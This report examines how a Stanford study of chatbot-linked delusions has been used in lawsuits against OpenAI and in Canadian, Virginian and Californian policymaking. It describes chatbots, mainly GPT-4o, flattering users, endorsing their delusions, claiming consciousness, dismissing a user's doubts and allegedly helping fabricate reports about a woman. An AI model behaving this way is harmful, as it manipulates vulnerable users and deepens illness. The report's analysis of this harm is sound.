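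Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. That is plausible, but according to the August scoping review, people in a first episode also often search online for an explanation of their strange experiences. Many may now ask a chatbot instead. Doctors may also ask a new patient more about recent habits than they ask someone they have treated for years.

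The team then sorted the 28 cases using the roles that Torous and his co-authors had proposed. They judged the chatbot to be an amplifier in 18 cases, the object of the delusion in 6, a catalyst in 3 and none of these in 1. They relied on medical notes, and nobody has validated the categories clinically. But the counts fit Torous's impression that catalysts are much rarer than amplifiers.

The 0.013% is probably too low, because it counts only patients whose clinicians recorded their chatbot use. Bergson and colleagues write that it "converges" with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. But neither figure can confirm the other, because OpenAI's is five times as high and counts users whose messages in one week showed such signs, whatever the cause, while the 0.013% counts patients whose illness a chatbot had worsened.

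Bergson and colleagues do not cite the Stanford study either, although they cite the test with the invented patient "Lee". They had diagnoses and medical histories but no chat transcripts, and they call for studies that follow patients over time and include chat logs.

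## What use is the study in lawsuits against chatbot developers?

An expert witness could use the study as background, to show that other people's conversations with chatbots went the same way as the user's. The study can't replace the user's chat logs or medical records, because a plaintiff has to prove what a chatbot did to one particular person. A lawsuit can bring together both kinds of evidence, which the Stanford and Vanderbilt teams never had in one place. A court can order the company to hand over the logs, and the plaintiff can supply the records.

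Nobody appears to have used the study in a lawsuit against a chatbot developer. Three web searches and a news search found no citation of it. Nor did a check of most of two complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) filed after the study came out, Tech Justice Law's *Lines v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) and Edelson PC's *Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), and the opening part of a third, Tech Justice Law's *Winters v. OpenAI, Inc* (2026). The search did not cover motions, rulings, expert declarations or the Florida Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI, so a citation may exist there.

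The lawyers in *Lines* did cite other academic work: clinical research on religious delusions in bipolar disorder, and an article on the ethical failings of chatbot counsellors that Moore and colleagues also cite. Leaving out the Stanford study may mean little, because plaintiffs only have to allege facts at this stage and expert evidence usually comes later. *Winters* is about medical advice that allegedly led to a pulmonary embolism, so a study of delusions is less relevant there.

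A news story that mentions both the study and a lawsuit, such as Patriquin's in The Logic, shows only that the reporter saw a connection. In the court filings found for this report, no company has had to respond to the study, so the defence arguments below are inferences unless they come from a named case.

### The lawsuits in the news

Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven of the suits against OpenAI in California on 6 November 2025, four months before the study came out. They represented families who had lost someone to suicide and people who said GPT-4o had made them delusional. In *Fox v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, Kate Fox alleges that ChatGPT convinced her husband, Joe Ceccanti, that he had broken maths and physics. He later jumped to his death from an overpass. In *Irwin v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Jacob Irwin alleges that the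 chatbot's "endless affirmations" gave him an "AI-related delusional disorder", which is his lawyers' term, not a recognised diagnosis.

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen M. Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted a petition to coordinate twelve suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over. The court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists at least five of the seven November suits among the twelve. The list includes the suit of Allan Brooks, who is alive, although MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) describes all twelve as wrongful-death suits.

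Coordination puts one court in charge of trial preparations because the cases raise common questions, as Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* explains. Each plaintiff still has to prove their own injury. In May, National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) described the plaintiffs as applying traditional product liability theories to a new technology. The news search found no later ruling in the coordinated cases. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

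The Soelberg case has led to two suits. In August 2025, a former tech worker named Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT had endorsed his beliefs that she was monitoring him and had tried to poison him through his car's vents. Adams's estate sued in state court, and its case joined the coordinated cases. Soelberg's estate sued separately about three weeks later, and OpenAI failed to stop that suit, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

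The Gemini case is Joel Gavalas's suit against Google over his son's death, reported about two weeks before the study. Gavalas blames Gemini's "manipulative design features", according to Intelligibberish's *Google Sued After Gemini Allegedly 'Coached' Man Into Fatal Delusion* (2026). OpenAI was also sued in British Columbia over the February 2026 shootings in Tumbler Ridge. It is unclear how far the two cases had progressed by late 2026.

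The plaintiff in *Doe* sued OpenAI under the name Jane Doe on 9 April 2026. She alleges that GPT-4o persuaded her ex-boyfriend that he had invented a cure for sleep apnea, then helped him write fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family and colleagues. She also alleges that OpenAI blocked his account in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, restored it the next day, and did nothing after she reported him that November.

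OpenAI says it suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, a judge ordered the company to keep the account blocked and to give Doe's lawyers the man's chat logs by 17 April. Doe had written her complaint without the logs, relying on emails and on the reports he sent her. His logs matter far more to her case than anyone else's. The order is the latest step found in the case.

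### Was the design defective?

Lines's lawyers set out California's two tests for defective design. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits.

On the question of what consumers expect from a chatbot, the Stanford logs could help a plaintiff whose transcript looks like an isolated case. They show many people whose chatbot, usually GPT-4o, told them that it had feelings or that their ideas were historic. But OpenAI would probably answer that the researchers excluded logs without delusions, and that nobody can judge an ordinary product from its worst conversations alone.

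Weighing the design's risks against its benefits would require knowing roughly how many people it harmed and how much it helped everyone else, and the study doesn't estimate either. OpenAI could also point out that some paying subscribers liked GPT-4o's warmth so much that they asked for it back.

Plaintiffs also want to show that a safer design was possible, and *DelusionEval*, the researchers' August follow-up, is more useful for this than the original study. In that test, GPT-4o endorsed delusions about twice as often as its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo. A plaintiff could argue that OpenAI had a model less prone to endorsing delusions before it released GPT-4o. The defence can fairly reply that GPT-4 Turbo was worse at discouraging self-harm, and that most of the excerpts contained GPT-4o's own earlier messages, which may have led it to continue the same pattern.

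Lines's own chats are more direct evidence for the point about safer design. Tech Justice Law alleges that in March 2025, GPT-4o spoke to him as Jesus for days. In October, after OpenAI had updated ChatGPT to respond better to people in distress, he asked it to "speak with the I AM". It offered support but told him it couldn't "role-play or impersonate a divine being".

The logs can't show why OpenAI built the model as it did. For evidence of that, Doe's lawyers rely on the company's own rules. They allege that guidelines from 2022 required the model to reject false premises, and that by May 2024 OpenAI had replaced them with an instruction to "not change or quit the conversation". In Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown*, a lawyer named Tauler compared this claim to the social media addiction litigation. The Stanford finding that conversations went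 on longer after romantic messages fits that theory. But the researchers write in their abstract that such messages could "promote or result from" heavy use, and a defence lawyer would surely quote that line.

### What could OpenAI have known?

The study's date matters most to claims of failure to warn, because a manufacturer in California must warn of dangers that were known, or knowable from the science of the time, when it made and sold the product.

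| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o |
| 21 March 2025 | OpenAI publishes research linking emotional use of ChatGPT with loneliness |
| Late March 2025 | Lines takes an overdose |
| April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws an "overly flattering" update to GPT-4o |
| August 2025 | OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-4o fell short in recognising delusion, and that safeguards can weaken in long conversations |
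| October 2025 | OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania |
| February 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
| March 2026 | The Stanford team posts its study |

OpenAI could not have learned anything from the study while it was selling GPT-4o to the people now suing. A plaintiff could argue at most that the warning signs were already in the company's records. Moore and colleagues found such signs with an automated tool, and OpenAI had the conversations and its own tools. But the researchers knew which 19 people to look at, whereas OpenAI would have had to find them among hundreds of millions. The Stanford tool also produced many false alarms.

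Much of the evidence in *Lines* has the same problem with dates, because most of OpenAI's admissions came after his overdose. His lawyers also miscalculate 0.07% of 800 million users as about 800,000 people, when it is 560,000. They cite a test in which OpenAI's experts approved of only 27% of the replies to "challenging" mental health conversations, and conclude that GPT-4o was probably failing in 73% of "critical" ones. This generalizes from a set of hard conversations, which is the same mistake as reading the Stanford percentages as rates for ordinary use.

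A related question is foreseeability, or whether a reasonable company would have expected this kind of harm. The logs help plaintiffs a little, because several people apparently arrived separately at similar themes, such as a conscious AI or a world-changing discovery. That looks more like a recurring hazard than unrelated accidents. The defence would reply that patterns are easy to see once someone has collected the bad cases.

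OpenAI could quote Moore in its defense. He said in Stanford University's article that people were using models in ways developers "likely never even intended or imagined". The remark doesn't settle much, because he was urging companies to act and the legal question is what a company should have foreseen. It would still be awkward for a plaintiff who had called him as a witness.

OpenAI has already argued along these lines in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company told a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Doe is in a stronger position if she can prove her allegations that OpenAI's own system flagged this particular man and that she reported him by name. The study's chat logs from 19 other people add very little to that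 evidence.

The study could be more useful to plaintiffs harmed after March 2026. OpenAI had supported the research and answered press questions about it, so it would struggle to deny knowing about the findings. However, these plaintiffs would have to show that newer models behaved similarly, because GPT-4o was no longer available in ordinary ChatGPT accounts by then.

### Did the chatbot cause the harm?

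Lawyers distinguish general causation, whether a chatbot can produce this kind of harm at all, from specific causation, whether it did so in the plaintiff's case. Earlier cases offer little guidance. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, a court let design and warning claims against Character Technologies go ahead in 2025, but the parties settled before it reached the merits. In another case, brought by the Raine family against OpenAI, the court had not yet ruled on causation.

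On general causation, the study gives detailed examples and shows the order of events within each chat, but it has no comparison group and no diagnoses. Psychiatrists still disagree about whether chatbots cause delusions or mostly worsen them, and the defence would quote the researchers' statement that "our work shows correlations". A plaintiff's expert would do better to present the study alongside clinical cases than to rely on it alone.

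The legal standard may be easier to meet than the scientific one. The plaintiffs in *Lines* and *Doe* allege that GPT-4o was a "substantial factor" in their injuries, which doesn't require it to be the only cause. A company might be liable if its chatbot made an existing illness much worse, even if the user would not have become ill without a prior vulnerability. Lines's lawyers also cite a California law that bars companies from arguing that an AI caused the harm "autonomously", but the law doesn't stop OpenAI from blaming an illness, a drug or another person.

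Lines's case shows how much a lawsuit can depend on one person's history. Doctors diagnosed him with bipolar disorder in 2024. On 10 February 2025, he had a manic episode on a flight, and three weeks later he told GPT-4o he believed he was the "son of man", a biblical title for Jesus. OpenAI could argue that the mania came first and would have run its course without the chatbot. His lawyers allege that he had never had such an intense episode before and had not been suicidal.

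They also have an exchange from that same conversation on 1 March. Lines wrote that he was "worried that I'm just in a crazy delusion", and GPT-4o told him that doubt was "part of the journey". A jury might find this more persuasive than any percentage from the Stanford paper, because Lines was questioning the belief himself when the chatbot talked him out of his doubts. But the exchange can't prove that a better answer would have prevented his overdose.

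Fortune reported that Soelberg's publicly available chats contain no specific discussion of killing himself or his mother, and that the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of withholding other chats. In *Fox*, Ceccanti's wife says he suffered withdrawal symptoms and a psychic break when he tried to stop using ChatGPT. A court can't use the Stanford logs to determine whether such reactions are common, because the logs don't record what happens after users stop chatting.

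The researchers' annotation codes might be more useful in court than their results. The annotation tool is public, so an expert could run it on a plaintiff's logs and count how often the chatbot endorsed a delusion or claimed to be conscious. People would have to check what the tool flagged, and the expert would need to compare the count with counts from the logs of similar users who came to no harm.

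A defence lawyer could challenge the study on several grounds. The paper contradicts itself on how often chatbots encouraged violence, and the labels behind that finding are unreliable. The team will not release the full logs because it wants to protect participants, so OpenAI's experts could not recheck the results from the published material. These problems would not necessarily keep the study out of court, but a judge or jury might give it less weight.

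### Allan Brooks and the overlap with the plaintiffs

Allan Brooks, who helped Moore and colleagues reach participants, is the plaintiff in Tech Justice Law's *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), one of the coordinated cases. There is nothing improper about this, because researchers who study an uncommon harm often find participants through people who have suffered it, and the team thanked Brooks in the paper.

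OpenAI's lawyers could still argue that a man with a financial interest in the outcome helped to assemble the evidence, and ask how many participants he referred and whether any of them were suing too. They could also point out that the seven suits were filed while the survey was still open, so some volunteers may have had a claim in mind when they decided what to upload.

The plaintiffs have reasonable replies. Brooks is not an author of the paper, which credits him only with helping to find people. The chat logs record what the chatbots wrote at the time, and OpenAI could check the ChatGPT conversations against its own records if it still has them. OpenAI also supported the research, so it would have trouble presenting the study as its opponents' project.

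Moore and colleagues do not name the participants. Some of the complaints may resemble the paper's summaries of the logs, but that doesn't show that a plaintiff took part, since grand discoveries and conscious chatbots are common themes in these cases. If a plaintiff turned out to be a participant, their lawyers could not present the study as fully independent support, because some of its data would come from their client.

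The researchers could address this by recalculating the results without that person. Most of the published rates are averages over 19 people, so leaving one out could move a rate by at most one-eighteenth, or about 5.6 percentage points. The figures for replies to suicidal and violent messages could change much more, because a few participants sent many of those messages.

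## How did lawmakers and public bodies use the study?

Few of the chatbot laws and bills of 2026 have a known connection to the study. Three of its authors testified before a Canadian Senate committee in April, and a Virginia legislative commission used the study's figures in an August report. Elsewhere, lawmakers were mostly responding to earlier events, especially the deaths of teenagers, and some of their measures would not have helped the adults whose chat logs the study examined.

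### What the researchers asked for

Moore and colleagues proposed that general-purpose chatbots should not produce messages that misrepresent their sentience or show romantic or platonic interest in users. A legislator could copy this proposal almost directly into a bill. In the researchers' reading of the logs, belief in a conscious chatbot came "upstream of other delusions", such as the belief that the user and the chatbot were making scientific discoveries together.

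They also want companies to share anonymised data on harm with independent researchers and public health authorities. The data would include borderline cases, in which worrying patterns of use led to no reported harm. These cases would supply the comparison group that the 19 logs lack. They want companies to publish the results of their safety experiments too, whatever the outcome.

The researchers are more tentative about how to respond to crises. Many participants had repeated crises while messaging the chatbot, so the researchers doubt that giving people a hotline number is enough. They suggest exploring an alternative in which crisis responders review flagged chats and join the conversation themselves.

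A month later, Stanford HAI described the policy proposals quite differently. According to the university's article, the researchers want lawmakers to treat alignment, the effort to make AI systems serve human interests, as a public-health issue. This would require standards for flagging sensitive conversations, more openness about safety training and clear rules for crisis escalation.

This is compatible with the paper, but the phrase about public health isn't in the paper's policy section. The university's article also leaves out the most specific proposal, a ban on claims of sentience and affection, which Entrepreneur had reported in March. A legislative aide who read only the article would have learned the general aim but not that proposal.

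### Objections to the proposed limits

People use chatbots to write stories, and a character in a story can be conscious or in love without deceiving anyone. Moore and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that one participant began by writing fiction with the chatbot and ended up believing that a character was real. But the researchers were looking for people who had come to harm, so this case doesn't show how many others write the same kind of story and come to no harm.

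A narrower rule would let the chatbot play a character but make it drop the role once the user seems to believe in it. That would be hard to automate, because the researchers' own tool needed many rounds of revision to separate role-play from sincere statements and still made mistakes.

The limit on platonic interest would affect far more people. In one of the paper's examples, a user thanks the chatbot for being "the best mental lab partner", and the chatbot replies that it is proud to have walked this with them. Many users would call that ordinary friendliness. Regulators would also struggle to enforce the limit, because the study's tool was far less reliable at recognising platonic affection than romance or claims of sentience.

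Some users may also benefit from a chatbot's warmth. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), reviews small studies, most lasting only days or weeks, in which users became less lonely, depressed or anxious. In one study of chatbots trained to treat mental health conditions, patients had improved after two months, but the benefit was negligible after three. The evidence that friendly chatbots help people is about as limited as the evidence that they harm them.

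Monitoring also produces false alarms. The Stanford tool wrongly flagged 12 user messages as suicidal and 51 as violent, out of roughly 180,000 that users sent. ChatGPT has about 900 million weekly users. If each sent ten messages a week and the tool made mistakes at the same rate, it would raise about 600,000 false alarms about suicide and more than 2.5 million about violence every week, far more than any crisis service could read. The real numbers could be very different, because most people write about other things than the 19 people in the study did.

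Each false alarm would also expose someone's private conversation to a stranger, and that conversation might be a draft of a crime novel or an account of an old grief. According to Stanford HAI, the researchers accept that privacy concerns could hinder filters that detect harmful use.

### The hearing in Ottawa

On 15 April 2026, Jared Moore, Eric Lin and Desmond Ong testified before the Standing Senate Committee on Transport and Communications, which was studying AI. The transcript, in the Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2026), is the clearest record of lawmakers hearing about the study.

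Moore told the senators that the team had analysed thousands of pages of real chat logs. He said that chatbots tended to agree with users even when the users were delusional, and that almost all the participants believed their chatbot was conscious or had a personality or extraordinary abilities. He gave no percentages and left out the results on suicidal and violent messages, which the press had covered heavily. Instead he described individual cases from the news, including Allan Brooks's.

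In the paper, the researchers suggest that companies commit to sharing data. Moore went further in Ottawa, telling senators that companies had been unwilling to share it and that legislators could compel them to. He also asked for rules to reduce sycophancy, which the paper's policy recommendations don't mention. No one raised the idea of crisis responders joining the chat.

Senator Paula Simons doubted that companies would give up humanlike chatbots, because they market them as humanlike. She said "the horse has bolted from the barn." Moore conceded that chatbots would sound weird without first-person pronouns. He suggested milder changes, such as warnings, delayed replies or an interface that looks less like texting a friend, but said nobody yet knows what effect they would have.

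Moore and Lin also told the senators about the study's main limits, which many newspaper readers had not heard about. Moore said the team could not estimate what percentage of users come to harm. Lin said doctors were unsure whether chatbots affect only people predisposed to delusions or also people with no known mental illness.

The written version, Moore, Lin and Ong's *Canada Policy Testimony* (2026), states that "all subjects in our study who experienced harm from AI companions were adults", and concludes that regulations should protect people of every age. The paper doesn't support the claim about adults, because only four participants, aged between 30 and 55, gave the team demographic information.

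The claim may well be true, since the team interviewed many of the participants and could have learned their ages that way, but the researchers don't explain how they knew. If the study accepted only adults, as research of this kind often does, the absence of minors would not be evidence about whom chatbots harm. Moore did not repeat the claim aloud. He said that the team was seeing cases among adults as well as children, which is enough to support the recommendation.

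When Simons asked how to get data out of companies, Moore pointed to California's "Senate Bill 53" as a model, mostly for cases involving suicide. He probably meant SB 243, which requires reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. A list of signed bills from the Governor of California (2025) shows that SB 53 deals with large AI developers and SB 243 with companion chatbots.

It is unclear what the senators did with the testimony. A later volume of the Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2026) shows that the committee was still studying AI on 5 May and that it privately discussed a draft report on an unnamed subject. The committee does not appear to have published a report on AI.

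Another Canadian Senate committee, on social affairs, published an interim report on AI later in the year, but the Stanford study does not appear in the report's summary or list of recommendations. Two of the committee's members, Dawn Arnold and Chantal Petitclerc, had attended Moore's testimony. The committee calls for a comprehensive legal framework for AI with an independent regulator. It also writes approvingly of Bill C-34, which the government introduced on 10 June and which would give chatbot services new responsibilities.

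Bill C-34 came eight weeks after the hearing, but it seems to have originated elsewhere. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor who testified before Moore that evening, belonged to the expert group advising on online harms legislation. She told the senators that the group had discussed chatbots that Monday, two days before the hearing. She also mentioned the shootings in Tumbler Ridge.

Canadian Members of Parliament had also heard from the Human Line Project, the group that referred most of the study's participants, before the study became public. Its head, Etienne Brisson, is on the witness list in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #24 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, and the House of Commons of Canada's *Evidence* (2026) dates that meeting to 26 January.

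### Virginia's report

JCOTS used the findings more than any other public body known to have read them. The Virginia legislature had sent it two chatbot bills to study, and its report was meant to help legislators decide whether to pursue such legislation again.

JCOTS refers in its main text only to "a 2026 study", but the 19 users and more than 390,000 messages clearly identify it as Stanford's. JCOTS correctly repeats the paper's rates for self-harm and its figure of a third for encouraging violent thoughts. It also mentions that the participants had themselves reported severe harm, which Stanford's own article omits. JCOTS leaves out how few messages the percentages are based on and the fact that human raters rejected most of the model's flags for encouraging violence.

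JCOTS makes a stronger causal claim than the paper does. It writes that the researchers identified chatbot behaviours that "contributed to" the participants' experience of harm, including "addictive engagement spirals", whereas Moore and colleagues describe their results as correlations. The commission is more careful in its executive summary, where it acknowledges little evidence of causal links between design and harm across the population.

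JCOTS cites the study in a passage on design to support the view that legislators should regulate features such as flattery and simulated emotion. It then recommends new legislation, and its first principle is to "mitigate extreme harms for all users". It also argues that lawmakers should not distinguish between companion chatbots and general-purpose ones that people use for company.

The Stanford logs would have been strong evidence for that last point, because every log with a known model came from ChatGPT. JCOTS instead relied mainly on surveys, including one in which British teenagers who used a chatbot as a companion mostly preferred ChatGPT. But the report also describes a test with simulated teenagers in crisis, in which general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time and companion chatbots only 22.2% of the time. Both kinds of chatbot can do harm, but some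 companion apps may need stricter rules.

JCOTS also makes the best case for acting on a study this small. It draws on the debate over social media, where researchers still disagree about the average effect on teenagers' mental health. Governments have often regulated other unsafe products because of documented harm to individuals, without waiting for population statistics. On this view, the 19 logs are useful because they document severe harm and what the chatbot wrote, even though they can't show how common such cases are.

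That argument works well for rules that place little burden on users, such as requiring companies to report incidents. It is less convincing for a ban on friendly chatbots, because how much harm a ban would do depends on how many people benefit from these chatbots, and nobody has measured that well.

Parts of the two Virginia bills resembled the researchers' proposals, although both bills came from a legislative session that opened in January, two months before the study. HB 635 would have made companies publish safety tests and an anonymised catalogue of incidents. SB 796 would have required operators with at least 500,000 monthly users to tell the Attorney General within 15 days about any death, suicide attempt or psychiatric emergency linked to their chatbot. These reports would not have covered the borderline cases that Moore and colleagues consider very informative.

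### The OECD's automated entry

The OECD lists the study in its incident monitor, but an AI system wrote the entry, so this hardly counts as use by a public body. The entry describes chatbots as "often" encouraging self-harm, but "often" is a poor description of the published figure, 9.9%. It would better describe the figure for violence.

According to the entry, the conversations also "led to" at least one suicide, though the paper doesn't establish why that participant died. An official who found the study through the monitor could easily mistake both statements for the researchers' findings. It is unclear whether officials in the EU, Britain or Australia have used the study at all.

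### California's crisis pause

California's AB 1988 deals with one of the failures in the Stanford logs, a chatbot that carries on talking to someone in crisis without getting them help. Assembly Member Gail Pellerin introduced the bill on 13 February 2026, about a month before the study came out. In the first version, the chatbot itself would have paused for 20 minutes after a second sign of crisis. An amendment of 14 April replaced the fixed pause with a human review, which works as follows:

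1. The company monitors conversations for a "credible crisis expression", a statement that, read in context, reasonably indicates that the user wants or intends to harm themselves or someone else.
2. After the first such statement, the chatbot acknowledges the user's distress, shows contact details for the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline and warns that a second will bring a pause. The conversation can then continue.
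3. After a second statement within 72 hours, the chatbot stops replying and shows the lifeline again.
4. A moderator who works for the company reads the exchange and decides what to do under the company's published policy. The moderator might end the pause, suspend the account or notify the authorities.

Moore and colleagues also want a person to look at flagged chats, but they want a crisis responder who talks to the user. Under AB 1988, the moderator needs no clinical training and doesn't have to talk to the user. The user gets a hotline number, which the researchers suspect is not enough, and loses access to the chatbot, which may be the only thing they are talking to. The bill sets no deadline for the review, so the user could be without the chatbot for hours.

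Supporters expect the pause itself to help. According to crisis counselling research cited in the bill's findings, interrupting a person's rumination can make them less distressed and impulsive. The *Bill Analysis* (2026) prepared for the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses many of the state's therapists, recommended supporting the bill.

A pause might have prevented some of the worst replies in the Stanford logs, but it would not have affected most of each delusional spiral. The researchers confirmed 151 messages about suicide or violence, fewer than one in a thousand of the messages users sent. Someone could spend months convinced that their chatbot was alive without triggering a pause. The limits Moore and colleagues propose would instead apply from the first message.

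The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis for the bill's hearing on 16 April, doesn't cite the delusions study. It mentions Stanford twice, which could confuse readers, but both mentions refer to other research. The committee cites Stanford computer scientists for Myra Cheng's research on sycophancy in everyday advice. The bill's sponsor, Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, cites a "2025 Stanford study" of how chatbots respond to people with serious mental health conditions, which is probably Moore's earlier test of therapy chatbots.

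The delusions study would have been relevant to the main objection to the bill, which came from the California Broadband & Video Association. The association said the bill defined companion chatbots too broadly and proposed a definition based on New York law, covering only software that a company designs, markets or optimises to simulate a relationship and that also asks users unprompted emotional questions. ChatGPT might well fall outside that definition. The committee argued that ChatGPT can be a companion chatbot, but it relied on the product's features and on remarks by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

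AB 1988 passed the Assembly and reached the state Senate on 21 May. According to GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site, Pellerin then asked to cancel three committee hearings in June, the last listed as the "final hearing". The Senate had not voted by 3 July, and the bill had apparently stalled. It is unclear what happened to it after that.

### Rules for children, evidence from adults

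Officials had taken up the subject before the Stanford team published its findings. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI developers about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They called these outputs dark patterns, a term for design that manipulates people. Moore and colleagues cite the letter.

California's SB 243, the companion chatbot law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, is older still. It requires companies to have a protocol for users of any age who express suicidal thoughts. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must also tell users that it is artificial. But the people in the Stanford logs generally knew they were talking to an AI. They mistakenly believed that it was conscious, and telling them it isn't human doesn't correct that belief.

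SB 243 gives extra protection to users whom the company knows to be minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. On the same day, Newsom announced that he had vetoed a stricter bill. According to Newsday (2025), the bill would have kept under-18s from using chatbots unless companies could ensure that the products would not encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversations. Newsom feared that it could amount to a total ban for minors.

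Eleven months later, Newsom signed 13 bills to protect children online, including one that limits teenagers' interactions with chatbots, according to CalMatters' *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

Senators introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, in October 2025, five months before the study. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 on 30 April 2026, after testimony from families. Such bipartisan support is rare for AI legislation, but the full Senate and the House would still have to pass the bill.

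| Measure | Date | Whom it would protect | Known connection with the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243, California | Signed October 2025 | All users, with extra rules for minors | None; it came first |
| GUARD Act, US Congress | Introduced October 2025 | Mainly minors | None |
| Attorneys general's letter | December 2025 | All users | Moore and colleagues cite it |
| HB 635 and SB 796, Virginia | Early 2026 | All users; HB 635 adds a ban for minors | JCOTS used the study in its report on them |
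| AB 1988, California | Introduced February 2026 | All users | None; it shares a concern with the study |
| Child safety laws, California | Signed September 2026 | Minors | None |

By the end of July, 16 states had passed chatbot legislation, and JCOTS counts ten bills with specific provisions for minors. According to JCOTS, some states concentrated on children because a White House executive order discouraging burdensome state AI laws made an exception for child safety.

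Adolescents are still developing impulse control, and Ong told Canadian senators that a teenager whose chatbot constantly flatters them might never learn to handle setbacks. He favoured tighter restrictions and a separate product for children over an outright ban.

None of these reasons implies that adults are safe. The four Stanford participants who gave their ages were all at least 30, so a law for minors would not have helped them. The California committee's analysis of AB 1988 lists eleven cases in which a chatbot allegedly contributed to or encouraged self-harm or suicide. Seven of those cases involved adults.
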